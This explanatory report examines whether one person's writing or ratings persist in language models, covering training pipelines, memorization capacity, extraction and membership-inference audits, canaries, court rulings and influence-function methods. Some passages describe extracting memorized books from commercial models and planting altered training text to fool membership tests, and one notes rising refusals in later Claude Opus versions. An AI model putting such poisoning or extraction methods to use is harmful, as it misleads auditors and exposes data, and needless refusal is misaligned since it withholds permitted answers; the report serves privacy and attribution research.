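# Whether one person's data and values persist in AI models through compression and retraining

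## What one person leaves in a model, and what happens to the model afterwards

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model is good at predicting what comes next in a very large body of writing. Millions of people wrote that material, most without this use in mind, and a smaller number later rated the model's answers. Developers then compress the model, train it further and eventually replace it. Some people hope that something of one particular person remains after these changes, while others hope that nothing does.

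Some writers hope to persist in AI models. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* reports that the economist Tyler Cowen and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen write partly for AI readers. The blogger Sean Goedecke wants an early "foothold in the training data". In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander lists the motives of people who write for AI as passing on knowledge, winning models over to their beliefs, and leaving enough of themselves for a later system to simulate.

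Other people want their data removed, and the law partly supports them. *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024), guidance from the French data protection regulator, CNIL, applies the European rights of erasure and objection to training datasets and to any model that does not count as anonymous. In May 2026 the Delhi High Court held that the right to be forgotten is part of the fundamental right to privacy. The case concerned online court records, but *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* (Mishra, 2026) reports that experts doubt AI developers could comply with such a right, because deleting a source does not delete what a model has already learned from it. Britain's regulator, the ICO, announced in October 2026 that ten large developers had made or promised changes, including better ways for people to exercise their rights. It had also found that many developers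 do not sufficiently understand whether their datasets contain personal data, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*.

Both groups need the same measurement, and a casual conversation with a chatbot is a poor substitute for it. A chatbot may describe an author correctly because it looked her up on the web, or decline to discuss her because a filter blocks its output, even though its weights are unchanged. *AI Companies Use Deceptive Tactics To Block Data Opt-Outs, Study Finds* (ETV Bharat, 2026) summarises a study by the digital-rights nonprofit EPIC, which points out that OpenAI's offer to "remove personal information from ChatGPT responses" covers the responses and not the underlying data.

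### How developers make a model

The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish the whole process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of developing a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, and the data is public.

Training starts with a corpus, a collection of text taken largely from web crawls. Developers measure it in tokens, the units a model reads, each about three quarters of an English word. Filters then discard much of the text. The pipeline for *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a mid-sized model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, blocks known malicious domains, keeps only web pages that a classifier confidently labels as English or Chinese, and drops repetitive or prohibited content. It would exclude an essayist's web pages written in Portuguese. Quality filters work document by document. *Towards Next-Generation LLM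 Training* (2026) describes scoring each item 0 (discard) or 1 (keep), so some of a person's essays can be kept while others are discarded.

Developers increasingly use models to grade documents. For the Portuguese models of *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), the developers had an existing model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, grade some documents for educational quality and toxicity, then trained small classifiers on those grades to sort the rest.

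Other filters follow the wishes of site owners. For *Apertus*, a Swiss project, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) left out documents whose owners had refused AI crawlers in robots.txt, the file where a site lists the crawlers it excludes. They also applied the refusals of January 2025 to copies from earlier crawls, and removed personally identifiable information. An author who publishes on someone else's platform depends on that platform's robots.txt.

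Deduplication removes repeated text. MinHash, a common method, reduces each document to a short fingerprint so that software can find near-copies without comparing every pair in full. The pipeline in *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) also looks for repeated passages inside otherwise different documents, which could catch a much-quoted paragraph. The scope of deduplication also matters. Ettinger and colleagues deduplicated across their whole corpus, whereas the Tucano developers deduplicated each snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, separately. When snapshots are treated separately, a blog post that appears unchanged in ten of them could enter the corpus ten times.

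Developers draw their training mix from what is left. Ettinger and colleagues drew a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion, deliberately repeating some of the better material.

Pretraining runs through this mix in batches. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program shifts the weights very slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. Olmo 3 then went through midtraining, a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of selected material, followed by a stage on long documents.

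Post-training turns the resulting model into an assistant. The Olmo 3 developers first trained it on example answers, some of them synthetic. They then used preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning came next, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Many developers get the scores from a reward model, a separate model trained on human comparisons. So a person can contribute at several points, by writing a web page, writing an example answer, or rating one answer above another.

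### How the model changes afterwards

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. At the 16 bits used in training, 32 billion weights take up about 64 gigabytes; at 4 bits they take up about 16. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so quantization rounds nearly every weight to a nearby value. Pruning deletes weights or whole parts of the network, such as layers, usually those that seem to matter least for test scores.

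Further training adjusts the model's weights again using new material, which may be unrelated to the old. Unlearning is a type of editing done after training that aims to make the model behave as if its developers had never used certain data.

In distillation, developers train a second model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing model, the teacher. The student may never be trained on the teacher's corpus. In replacement, a developer retires a model and puts a successor in its place. The successor may be trained on the old model's corpus or outputs, or start from its weights, but it may also have very little in common with the old model.

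Self-reconstruction means that a model helps make its successor by writing training examples, scoring candidate answers, or supplying the weights from which the new training run begins. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement, and puts 340 of them in a class where a system generates data, rewards or teacher signals that update its own weights. Agents that design and train their successors are at the far end of the survey's scale. Nearly all the papers describe something less autonomous, in which the signal is automatic and people audit the outcome. The survey covers practice inside the leading companies only as far as those companies publish it.

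Through self-reconstruction, a contributor can influence a successor model indirectly. Her essays might be missing from the successor's corpus but still have shaped the older model that wrote part of it.

### What counts as a trace

A trace is a difference between two models: one trained with a contributor's material, the other trained by the same recipe without it. Write D for all the training material and c for the contributor's part. Choose any behaviour f that yields a number, such as the probability of a given sentence or the share of answers that favour one side of a dispute. Then

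trace of c in f = average of f over models trained on D − average of f over models trained on D without c

The averages are needed because training is partly random. Two runs on identical data produce slightly different models when their starting weights and document order are random, so a difference no larger than that variation is not evidence of a trace. A null result also applies only to the behaviour tested. A model that can't recite a line of an author's work may still answer a question differently because it was trained on that work.

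Someone first has to decide what belongs to c. Removing an author's own pages leaves the reposts, the long quotations and everything other people wrote about her. If an older model helped produce the data, a strict comparison would also require rebuilding that model without her. These choices can change the answer, and people may reasonably make them differently depending on why they are asking. A writer who hopes to persuade future models cares about what her own essays added, while someone who wants her personal information removed may care little who wrote the page with her home address on it.

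The comparison is exact in principle, but it is expensive. Training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at market rates, according to Ettinger and colleagues, and one comparison would need at least one more run of that kind. CNIL nonetheless treats retraining as the remedy to consider when a developer still has the data and the burden is not disproportionate, and it lets developers handle several requests in one periodic run. CNIL describes each item's contribution to the weights as "diffuse" and says developers generally cannot identify the weights that correspond to one person. Most available tests therefore estimate the result of the comparison without retraining the model.

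The word "trace" covers at least five different things, and they enter a model by different doors.

Verbatim text is the easiest trace to recognise, because the model continues a passage word for word when given its opening. It is also the trace developers have worked hardest to suppress. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained with the Goldfish objective, which limits a model's ability to regenerate its training text, and report that it suppressed recitation even of passages that appeared 128 times in training. Performance on other tasks held up, so the model was evidently still learning from its corpus, and its failure to recite a passage is only weak evidence that it learned nothing else from it.

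Facts about a person, such as an employer or a criminal conviction, often come from other people's writing. These facts can survive any rewording, and a model can also get them wrong. CNIL counts an output about an identifiable person as personal data even if it is inaccurate. According to Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*, the ICO holds that a model may itself fall under data protection law when someone could use it to single a person out, link records about that person, or extract the data.

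Style and associations, such as a turn of phrase or a habit of mentioning two ideas together, are harder to trace to one person. Post-training is known to change style in general. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave models the openings of human texts and compared the continuations with the human originals. Starting from each word, they measured the longest run of words that also appears in a large collection of mostly human text from before 2023. In all five genres they tried, the human continuations had the longest runs, followed by those of pretrained models and then post-trained models. Post-training thus moved the models away from human writing as a whole, which suggests that an individual's style would also have trouble persisting, but the experiment didn't track any individual's style.

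The values a person argues for in essays would persist in a model if having those essays in the corpus changed what the model recommends or defends, for example on the treatment of animals. This could happen without the model reproducing any of the person's sentences. Alexander expects post-training to overwhelm any such effect on sensitive subjects like religion.

When a rater picks answer A over answer B, the choice reaches the model through preference tuning or a reward model. The rating contains none of the rater's own prose, so a search for memorized text would find no trace of the rater.

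### An author with two million words

An author who has published 2 million words on the open web, about twenty full-length books, has written roughly 2.7 million tokens, at three quarters of a word per token. The Apertus models trained on 15 trillion tokens, so if the corpus contained each of her pages once, she would account for one token in 5.6 million. She would account for one in 2.2 million in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, and one in 7.8 million in the corpus of *JoyAI-LLM Flash*. The larger Olmo 3 model trained on nearly 700,000 batches of about 8 million tokens each, so all her published work would fill a third of one batch.

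Developers do not use the corpus in that form, so her share of it does not show that she cannot matter.

Repetition alone can change our author's share by orders of magnitude. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, describes a 300-billion-token version of the midtraining mix that includes its Wikipedia data and its question-and-answer pages from Stack Exchange four times each. If our author's words had been in a source repeated that often, she would have supplied about one token in 28,000 at that stage, two hundred times her share of the 15-trillion-token corpus. A strict filter could just as well have removed her words entirely. Even a text's presence in a published mix does not quite prove that a model trained on it. The larger Olmo 3 model stopped pretraining at 5.5 trillion of its 5.9 trillion tokens, so if the order was random, a document that appears once had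 about a 7 percent chance of never being used.

Her share of the training text also varies by topic. Suppose half her words concern the history of one small fishing port, and the entire corpus holds 13 million tokens about that port, a tenth of them hers. The model might depend heavily on her writing when answering questions about the port, but hardly at all when answering questions about inflation. Her share of the whole corpus averages over these differences. It also doesn't account for a model's limited capacity to memorize specific text, and it doesn't apply to ratings, which are used later in training and in far smaller datasets.

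An audit for this author therefore starts by testing whether the original model stores her text. The auditor then measures how much her material changed the model's behaviour and compares that with the most that one contributor could have changed it under the training method used. Values and ratings need separate tests, because a model can absorb either without storing a recognisable sentence. The auditor needs all these results as a baseline before repeating the tests on the quantized or pruned version, then after further training, and finally on the successor.

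## Testing whether a person's text is stored in a model

### How much room there is

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the limit on how much information a model's weights can hold. They trained small models on sequences of random tokens, which follow no pattern, so a model can get better at predicting them only by storing them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Picking one of 2,048 equally likely tokens takes 11 bits, so each sequence contained 704 bits of information. After training, the team calculated how many fewer bits it would take to write out the same sequences using the model's predictions, and counted that saving as what the model had stored. They repeated this with larger and larger datasets until the saving stopped growing.

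The storage limit was about 3.6 bits per weight in models with 100,000 to 20 million weights. Training at 32-bit precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Other set-ups give lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier measurements of 2 bits per weight when each fact appears 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appears 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits for its family of small models.

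At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If its 15 trillion training tokens shared that capacity equally, the author's 2 million words (2.7 million tokens) would get about 5,200 bits. That is 650 bytes, enough for roughly a hundred words of plain text. At 0.78 bits per weight, her share would be 140 bytes. Both numbers are extrapolations, since the largest model in the 3.6-bit experiment was 400 times smaller than this one.

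### Why some text gets more of it

Models memorize some passages more readily than others, and repetition is the most obvious reason. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) summarises earlier work in which memorization rises with the number of copies of a passage in the corpus and with the size of the model. Larger models also need fewer presentations of a sentence to memorize it, and in the paper's own experiments some large models needed only one. A blog post that survives deduplication in ten copies is therefore much more likely to be memorized than a post that appears once.

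Predictable text takes up less room. Morris and colleagues define what a model has memorized of a text x as a saving over what general knowledge of language already provides:

memorization of x = bits needed to encode x using a reference model − bits needed using the reference model and the tested model together

The reference model, usually a larger one trained on far more text, stands in for general knowledge. If it needs 90 bits to encode a sentence and the tested model needs 60, the tested model has memorized 30 bits of that sentence. If both need 60, the tested model has memorized nothing, even if it can finish the sentence perfectly. So the few hundred bytes memorized from an author could all be for her odd names, figures and turns of phrase, since any model can predict her connecting phrases.

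Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that the most accurate learning algorithm has to memorize some examples that look like noise. Much real data consists of many small categories, and a training set often contains just one example of a category. The algorithm can't distinguish an error from the only example of a real category. If it ignores all such examples, it will fail on every rare category it meets later, and together these can make up a sizeable part of the data. By this argument, memorizing the only essay about a fishing port should improve a model's accuracy more than memorizing the thousandth essay about inflation. But Feldman's theorems are about classifiers, which assign labels, and they don't predict that any particular essay will be stored.

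Feldman measured memorization of an example by comparing a learner's accuracy on it when trained with and without that example. Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied this measure to language models, calling it counterfactual memorization. Any single copy of a nursery rhyme scores near zero, because models trained without that copy can still reproduce the rhyme from other copies. Because retraining takes a lot of computation, researchers compute the measure using many small models, each trained on a random subset of a corpus.

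Larger models tend to answer more questions about obscure facts correctly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a preprint from the company Pine AI, tested 201 models on factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Release date made almost no difference at a given size, so newer training methods don't seem to pack obscure facts into fewer weights. However, part of the relation between size and accuracy comes from the study's design, because Li sorted the questions by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped those that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

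Some of Li's questions asked for a computer scientist's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not answer reliably for researchers with 10 to 50 citations. Citation counts predicted recognition imperfectly, as models often failed to recognise people whose citations were spread over many incremental papers. Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. From version 4.6 to 4.8, each Claude Opus model scored lower and refused more often than the last, which Li attributes to caution rather than to the models getting smaller.

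### Running the extraction test

The best passages for an extraction audit are ones that only this author would write, that nobody else has quoted, and that she published before the model's training data ends. They should be full of words a reader couldn't guess. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compared fine-tuned models (models given further training on a smaller set of texts) with the models they came from. The evidence of training was concentrated at words the model failed to predict, because both versions get the easy words right. The auditor should also fix the list of passages before testing, because adding more after seeing the first results would bias the audit toward passages that happened to succeed.

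Tests for memorized personal information need to score the sensitive words separately. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, scored each token of a passage. In the two passages their test rated as most strongly memorized, the average scores were 0.45 and 0.44, but the private details averaged only 0.24 and 0.18, so the model had mostly memorized the words around them. A passage with a low average score could also contain a memorized phone number.

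The auditor then switches off web search and gives the model the opening of each passage. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) used the first half of the passage and sampled 50 or 100 continuations, because the test improved as they drew more samples. If a model fails to reproduce a passage in a chat window, that is weak evidence that the passage isn't stored, because the model may have refused or a filter may have blocked the text. If the model's weights can be downloaded, the auditor can skip the sampling and calculate the probability the model assigns to the true continuation.

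Hallinan and colleagues compared a continuation with the original by measuring how much of the true second half reappears in it in unbroken runs of at least a set length. One option is to keep only the sample that matches most closely. A model will rarely reproduce an unseen passage closely by luck, so one close match can be stronger evidence than many loose ones.

The auditor then has to run the same procedure on matched text that the model cannot have seen. Without that control, the auditor can't tell storage from good guessing. When Morris and colleagues trained models on large deduplicated datasets, the models could complete a few training passages exactly, but they completed unseen passages at nearly the same rate. The best controls for an author are pieces she wrote in the same period and never put online. As a second check, the auditor can test the original passages on an older model,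 trained before she wrote them. If the older model completes them equally well, they are easy to guess.

Essays published after the training data ends are easier to find, but they mention new events, and a model may do worse on them for that reason alone. Hallinan and colleagues report results for both kinds of comparison as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen outside text. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC for GPT-4 was 0.84 when they compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles written after March 2024, and 0.57 when they compared older and newer versions of the same article summaries. The second comparison is also harder because the newer version may keep much of the older text, but differences in date and topic may still explain a large part of the first result.

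Finally, the auditor combines the results from all the passages. If 1 percent of the control passages score above some threshold, about two of 200 passages by the author should do so by chance. If twelve do, chance is a very poor explanation, provided the passages are reasonably independent. Ten excerpts from one essay provide little more evidence than one. The auditor can reuse the same passages and controls to test a quantized copy or a student model.

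Extraction can recover much more than a few sentences from famous books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long, nearly verbatim passages of in-copyright books from commercial models by repeatedly asking them to continue. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tests many books individually, sliding a window along each text and calculating how likely the model is to produce the next passage. But results for a novel quoted on thousands of websites are a poor guide to whether a model has stored the work of an essayist whose pages appear once.

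A model may have trained on a passage even if testers cannot extract it. Some of the small models that Morris and colleagues trained could not complete any of their training passages, but a statistical test still distinguished those passages from ones the models had not trained on, with a score of 0.97 out of 1.

### Membership inference

That statistical test is membership inference. It gives each text a score and declares the text a member of the training data if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the text. Loss alone is misleading, because a model predicts plain prose well whether or not it trained on it. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) lists common corrections, such as dividing the loss by the size of the text after file compression. A more principled correction uses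 reference models, which also appear in the test by Tao and Shokri:

score of x = log (probability of x under the tested model ÷ average probability of x under the reference models)

The full test adds a second term for how far the model's predictions about other text have shifted. A high score means the model assigns the text a higher probability than comparable reference models do. The test works best if the reference models were not trained on the text, which is hard to guarantee for anything widely copied on the web.

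A test's quality depends on two rates. The true positive rate is the share of training texts that it correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of texts outside the training data that it wrongly flags. An auditor who plans to accuse a developer needs a very low false positive rate, even if the test then misses most of the training texts.

Large training sets make the task harder. When Morris and colleagues trained a model with about 1.5 billion weights on 19 million, 77 million and 171 million passages, the loss test scored 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55, where guessing scores 0.5. A formula they fitted to results like these predicts that the test becomes useless at 100 or more training tokens per weight. The model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens has 1,875. The prediction applies to an average passage in deduplicated text, so a strange or much-repeated passage could still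 be detected.

More elaborate tests work better than loss alone. *Anchored or Drifting* (Łapacz and Pawlak, 2026) uses repeated self-generation, in which the model continues a passage, its output becomes part of the next input, and the oldest tokens drop out until none of the original passage remains. The generated text tends to stay closer to the original passage, and for longer, if the model trained on it. The method adds measurements of this drift to existing scores.

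The researchers tested the method on several models with public training data, including Pythia-6.9B. On Pythia, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, the loss test identified 13.2 percent of training passages alone and 23.9 percent with the drift measurements added. Adding them to the strongest existing test raised its detection rate from 18.4 to 24.3 percent. Using the same number of queries on altered copies of the passage instead lowered that test's rate to 10.2 percent, so the improvement did not come from extra queries.

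These averages cover seven kinds of text, and results vary widely among them. For collections of mathematics problems, the loss test's result rose from 30.8 to 75.9 percent. For general web pages, which are closest to an essayist's work, it rose from 6.3 to 11.3 percent, and for posts on the Hacker News forum, from 2.4 to 5.2 percent. A test this weak on ordinary prose will miss most of what an author contributed. Łapacz and Pawlak describe its output as statistical evidence, not definitive proof.

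Some tests need only the text that a commercial model returns. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) estimates the probability of each word by sampling many continuations. On GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku, this method identified an average of 42 percent of training texts at a false positive rate of 5 percent. The makers of these models don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to presume which texts were in it, and any mistakes they make will distort the measured error rates.

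*Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (Sun and Cai, 2026) examines how well a model predicts each word given more or less of the preceding text. The method's average AUROC ranges from 0.914 to 0.983 across five models. But it has to learn from texts already labelled as inside or outside the model's training data, and an author testing a closed model has no reliable source of such texts.

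Even when a test's error rates are known accurately, the probability that a flagged text was in the training data also depends on how likely that seemed before the test. If a test flags 42 percent of texts that were in the training data and 5 percent of texts that weren't, a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by 8.4. This raises an auditor's initial estimate of 50 percent to 89 percent, but raises an initial estimate of 10 percent to only 48 percent.

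### Why a positive result is rarely proof

The false positive rate is an estimate, and its accuracy depends on the comparison texts, which should resemble the person's writing but be absent from the training data. For a large web corpus, few such texts exist. Anything similar to the person's published work from the same years was probably on the web too, and anything newer differs in date. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) points to benchmarks so badly matched that a classifier can separate training texts from comparison texts without using the model.

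If a developer leaves out an author's website but trains on reposts and quotations of her work, the test may still flag her original pages. This result is correct if she wants to know whether her sentences reached the model by any route, but it would wrongly support a claim that the developer copied a particular page. In response, some researchers also count close paraphrases as part of the training data, which makes the definition more sensible but means the test no longer identifies the source.

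Mangaokar and colleagues show that an outsider can also manipulate the result under either definition. The attacker takes a text close to the target and alters it until it no longer counts as close, while keeping its effect on the test. If the altered text ends up in the training data, the model looks as though it trained on the target. An author could use this to make a false copyright claim against an honest developer. Swapping a single training passage was also enough to make a test miss a text the model had trained on. The experiments used fine-tuning, where each text has more weight than in pretraining, and the attacks pushed existing tests well below chance. The paper also proves that the more accurate a test is on clean data, the easier it is to manipulate.

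A developer can also dispute a positive result. Mangaokar and colleagues cite work in which a dishonest model owner produces a certificate that training without the text could have produced the same model. Membership inference is therefore more useful for finding where to look than for settling a dispute, which may require the developer's training records.

### Testing an author's work as a whole

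*User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) defines user inference as finding out whether a model was trained on any of a person's data, without knowing which exact texts were used. User inference differs from authorship attribution, which picks the likely writer of a text from a known group.

*Source-balanced Capped Fisher* (2026) gives the example of a news organisation that suspects a developer of using its articles in a model update. The model may predict the tested articles better even if none of them were in the update, because it picked up the organisation's topics or writing patterns from other articles. Similarly, our author can get a positive result because of essays she didn't test. The result could also come from a colleague who covers the same subjects in a similar voice, so the controls should include other writers in her field.

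An auditor can combine evidence from several documents with Fisher's method, a standard statistical tool. Each document's score is converted to a p-value, the probability of a score at least that high if the author's work had not been used. The auditor adds up −2 × ln(p) over all the documents and compares the total with what chance would produce. A single outlier can dominate the sum, which is a reason to limit how much any one document can add, as *Source-balanced Capped Fisher* does.

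Pooling many weak results can produce a fairly strong one. Łapacz and Pawlak report that in several of their settings, which include image models, they needed 300 to 500 samples to reach a p-value of 0.01 with existing scores and fewer than 150 after adding the drift measurements. A writer with 2 million words can easily supply 150 passages, but finding 150 equally good controls is harder.

Planted markers, which researchers call canaries, avoid the problem of controls, but only for text that developers have not yet collected. The author generates 1,000 random phrases of the same form, publishes one chosen at random and keeps the other 999 private. Later she measures the probability the model assigns to each phrase. If the model never trained on the published phrase, the chance that it ranks first is 1 in 1,000. She knows this false positive rate exactly because she chose the phrase at random.

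Quality filters also tend to remove random strings, and a phrase that appears once may leave too little trace to measure. Ordinary wording is a less noticeable marker. For each of 20 essays, the author could write two equally natural closing sentences and toss a coin to choose which one to publish. A model that never trained on the essays should prefer the published version about ten times, and has about a 2 percent chance of preferring it 15 or more times. The unpublished versions have to stay private, so she could not type them into a service that may train on users' input. A positive result would still not show whether the model learned the sentences from her site or from someone who quoted them.

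### Whether the weights count as a copy

Courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain its training data. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for the German music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, holding that the weights contained song lyrics the models could reproduce and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. In the same month the High Court in London decided in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the pictures. Both are first-instance rulings, made under different statutes and about different kinds of model. Data protection bodies have also disagreed. Hamburg's regulator argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, rejected any general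 answer. Under its Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain that data from it, by deliberate extraction or through ordinary queries. CNIL and the ICO take a similar approach, so the results of extraction and membership tests can decide whether data protection law applies to a model.

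## Measuring how much one contributor changed a model

Extraction and membership tests can show that a model was trained on someone's writing, but they don't measure how differently it would behave without that writing. A paragraph that the model can reproduce word for word may have no effect on its other answers.

### Leaving out a whole person

The basic measure is leave-one-out influence, which is how much a chosen behaviour changes when you remove one item from the training data and retrain the model. For a contributor, the item is everything she supplied, c. Her trace is her influence on the behaviour, f, averaged over many training runs. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) call the result of removing a whole group a leave-group-out effect, as distinct from the effect of removing a single document. The distinction matters when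 an author repeats herself, because removing one of ten essays that make the same argument may change almost nothing, while removing all ten may change how the model answers.

Training the larger Olmo 3 model cost $2.75 million, so retraining it once for each of a million contributors would cost $2.75 trillion. Nearly all work on influence therefore starts from an existing model.

### The influence function

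The usual estimate comes from robust statistics. Its derivation starts by giving one document, z, slightly more weight in training. Let θ stand for the model's weights, N for the number of documents, and L for the loss on a document. With extra weight ε on z, training minimises

average loss over all N documents + ε × L(z)

At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction. The list of slopes, one for each of the model's weights, is called the gradient. So the new minimum satisfies

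gradient of the average loss + ε × gradient of L(z) = 0

When ε was zero, the first term was zero by itself. Now the weights have to shift until the first term cancels the second. How far they shift depends on the curvature matrix H, which records how fast the gradient of the average loss changes as each weight moves. For a small shift, that gradient changes by H × shift, so

shift in θ = −ε × H⁻¹ × gradient of L(z)

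The inverse matrix H⁻¹ makes the shift small in directions where moving the weights would quickly raise the loss on everything else. The last step projects the shift on the behaviour of interest, by multiplying it by the gradient of f. Each document has weight 1/N in the average, so including it corresponds to ε = 1/N. Adding up a contributor's documents gives

estimated influence of c on f = −(1/N) × gradient of f · H⁻¹ × sum of the gradients of her documents

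The same formula works for ratings if L is the loss of a reward model.

A model with a single weight, θ, shows how accurate the estimate can be. Suppose each document is a number, and the loss on it is half the squared distance between θ and that number. The θ that minimizes the average loss is the average of the documents, the gradient for a document is θ minus its value, and the curvature is 1. Of 1,000,000 documents, 999,900 have the value 0 and the contributor's 100 have the value 2. The average is 0.0002 with her documents and 0 without them, so her true influence on θ is 0.0002.

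The formula needs only the finished model. Each of her documents has a gradient of 0.0002 − 2, or −1.9998, and the hundred add up to −199.98. Dividing by a million and reversing the sign gives 0.00019998, which is 0.01 percent too low. The error grows with her share of the data; if she had written half the documents, the formula would have given half her true influence.

Language models don't meet the assumptions behind this result. The formula requires a true minimum with positive curvature in every direction, but developers rarely train until the loss stops falling, and the loss often curves downwards or not at all in some directions. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the usual repairs to H change what the formula estimates, so that it no longer matches leave-one-out. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid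 and colleagues, 2025) derives influence functions in a different way that avoids the strictest of these assumptions. H is also too big to use directly, since it would have 64 billion billion entries for a model with 8 billion weights.

### How the main methods work

K-FAC approximates the curvature one layer at a time, replacing each layer's curvature matrix with a product of two much smaller ones. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its full matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, whereas K-FAC stores two matrices of 16.8 million entries each. Fitting these two matrices takes one pass over the training data. A variant called EK-FAC makes a further pass to correct them.

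Gradient similarity ignores curvature and compares the gradient of a document with the gradient of f. If the two align, a training step on the document also changes the behaviour. TrackStar compresses the gradients, adds a rough curvature correction, and scales every gradient to the same length so that a few huge ones don't dominate. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied it to an 8-billion-weight model and 365 million passages, and reported that the computation required grows in proportion to the size of the model and the data. Because the scaling removes the gradients' lengths, the scores can rank documents but can't measure how much any of them changed the model.

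*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) drops the assumption that training reached a minimum. Training is a series of small updates, each of which depends on how much weight the documents in its batch receive. *MAGIC* applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through every update to compute the exact slope of f with respect to each document's weight. One backward pass covers every contributor, but only for one behaviour. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to reduce the computation needed to study many behaviours by estimating all their scores from a limited number of passes.

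An auditor can estimate a contributor's effect without gradients by retraining on random subsets of the data, the approach behind counterfactual memorization. The auditor trains each model on all the data from a random set of contributors, then fits a simple formula that predicts f from who was included. The coefficient for a contributor estimates her average effect. The runs take a lot of compute, but the same runs provide estimates for all the contributors.

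Shapley values come from the theory of dividing a joint payoff fairly. Contributors join the training data one at a time in a random order, and a contributor's value is the average change in f when she joins, over all possible orders. Suppose two columnists report the same fact, and the model learns it from either one. Each has a leave-one-out influence of zero, because the other's column remains, but a Shapley value of one half, because she arrives first in half the orders. The Shapley value seems the fairer basis for paying her, but it is the wrong measure for an erasure request, where everyone else's work stays in. Even 20 contributors give more than a million subsets to train on, and *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shapley values take too much computation to be practical even for small models.

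| Method | Question it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | What if the developer had trained without her work? | A full training run per contributor and seed |
| K-FAC influence | What if her work had counted slightly less, and the weights had settled nearby? | One pass over the data, plus a gradient per text |
| Gradient similarity | What would one more training step on her work change? | A gradient per text |
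| MAGIC | What if her work had counted slightly less in this exact run? | A backward pass through training per behaviour |
| Random subsets | How does f differ, on average, between models with and without her? | Many training runs, shared by all contributors |
| Shapley value | What does she add on average, whoever else is included? | Training runs on a vast number of subsets |

These questions have different answers even without approximation. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an image classifier simple enough to calculate effects exactly. They ranked the training examples by the effect of one extra training step, and again by the effect of a tiny reweighting followed by full re-optimisation. The two rankings were nearly unrelated. So two methods can disagree about an author's influence without either being wrong.

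The choice of f can matter just as much. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions after corrupting some of the answers and some of the explanations. When f measured the model's preference for the final answer, the methods scored 0.64 to 0.94 at finding the corrupted answers, where 1 is perfect. When f was the loss on the explanation, the scores fell to between 0.11 and 0.13.

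### How much the result varies between runs

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five copies of a model with 300 million weights on the same 200 million tokens, varying only the starting weights and the order of the data. The final loss had a standard deviation of about 0.008. If leaving out one contributor's data raised the average loss by 0.001, an auditor would need about 540 runs with her data and 540 without it before the difference was twice its standard error. An effect as large as the standard deviation would need about eight runs of each kind.

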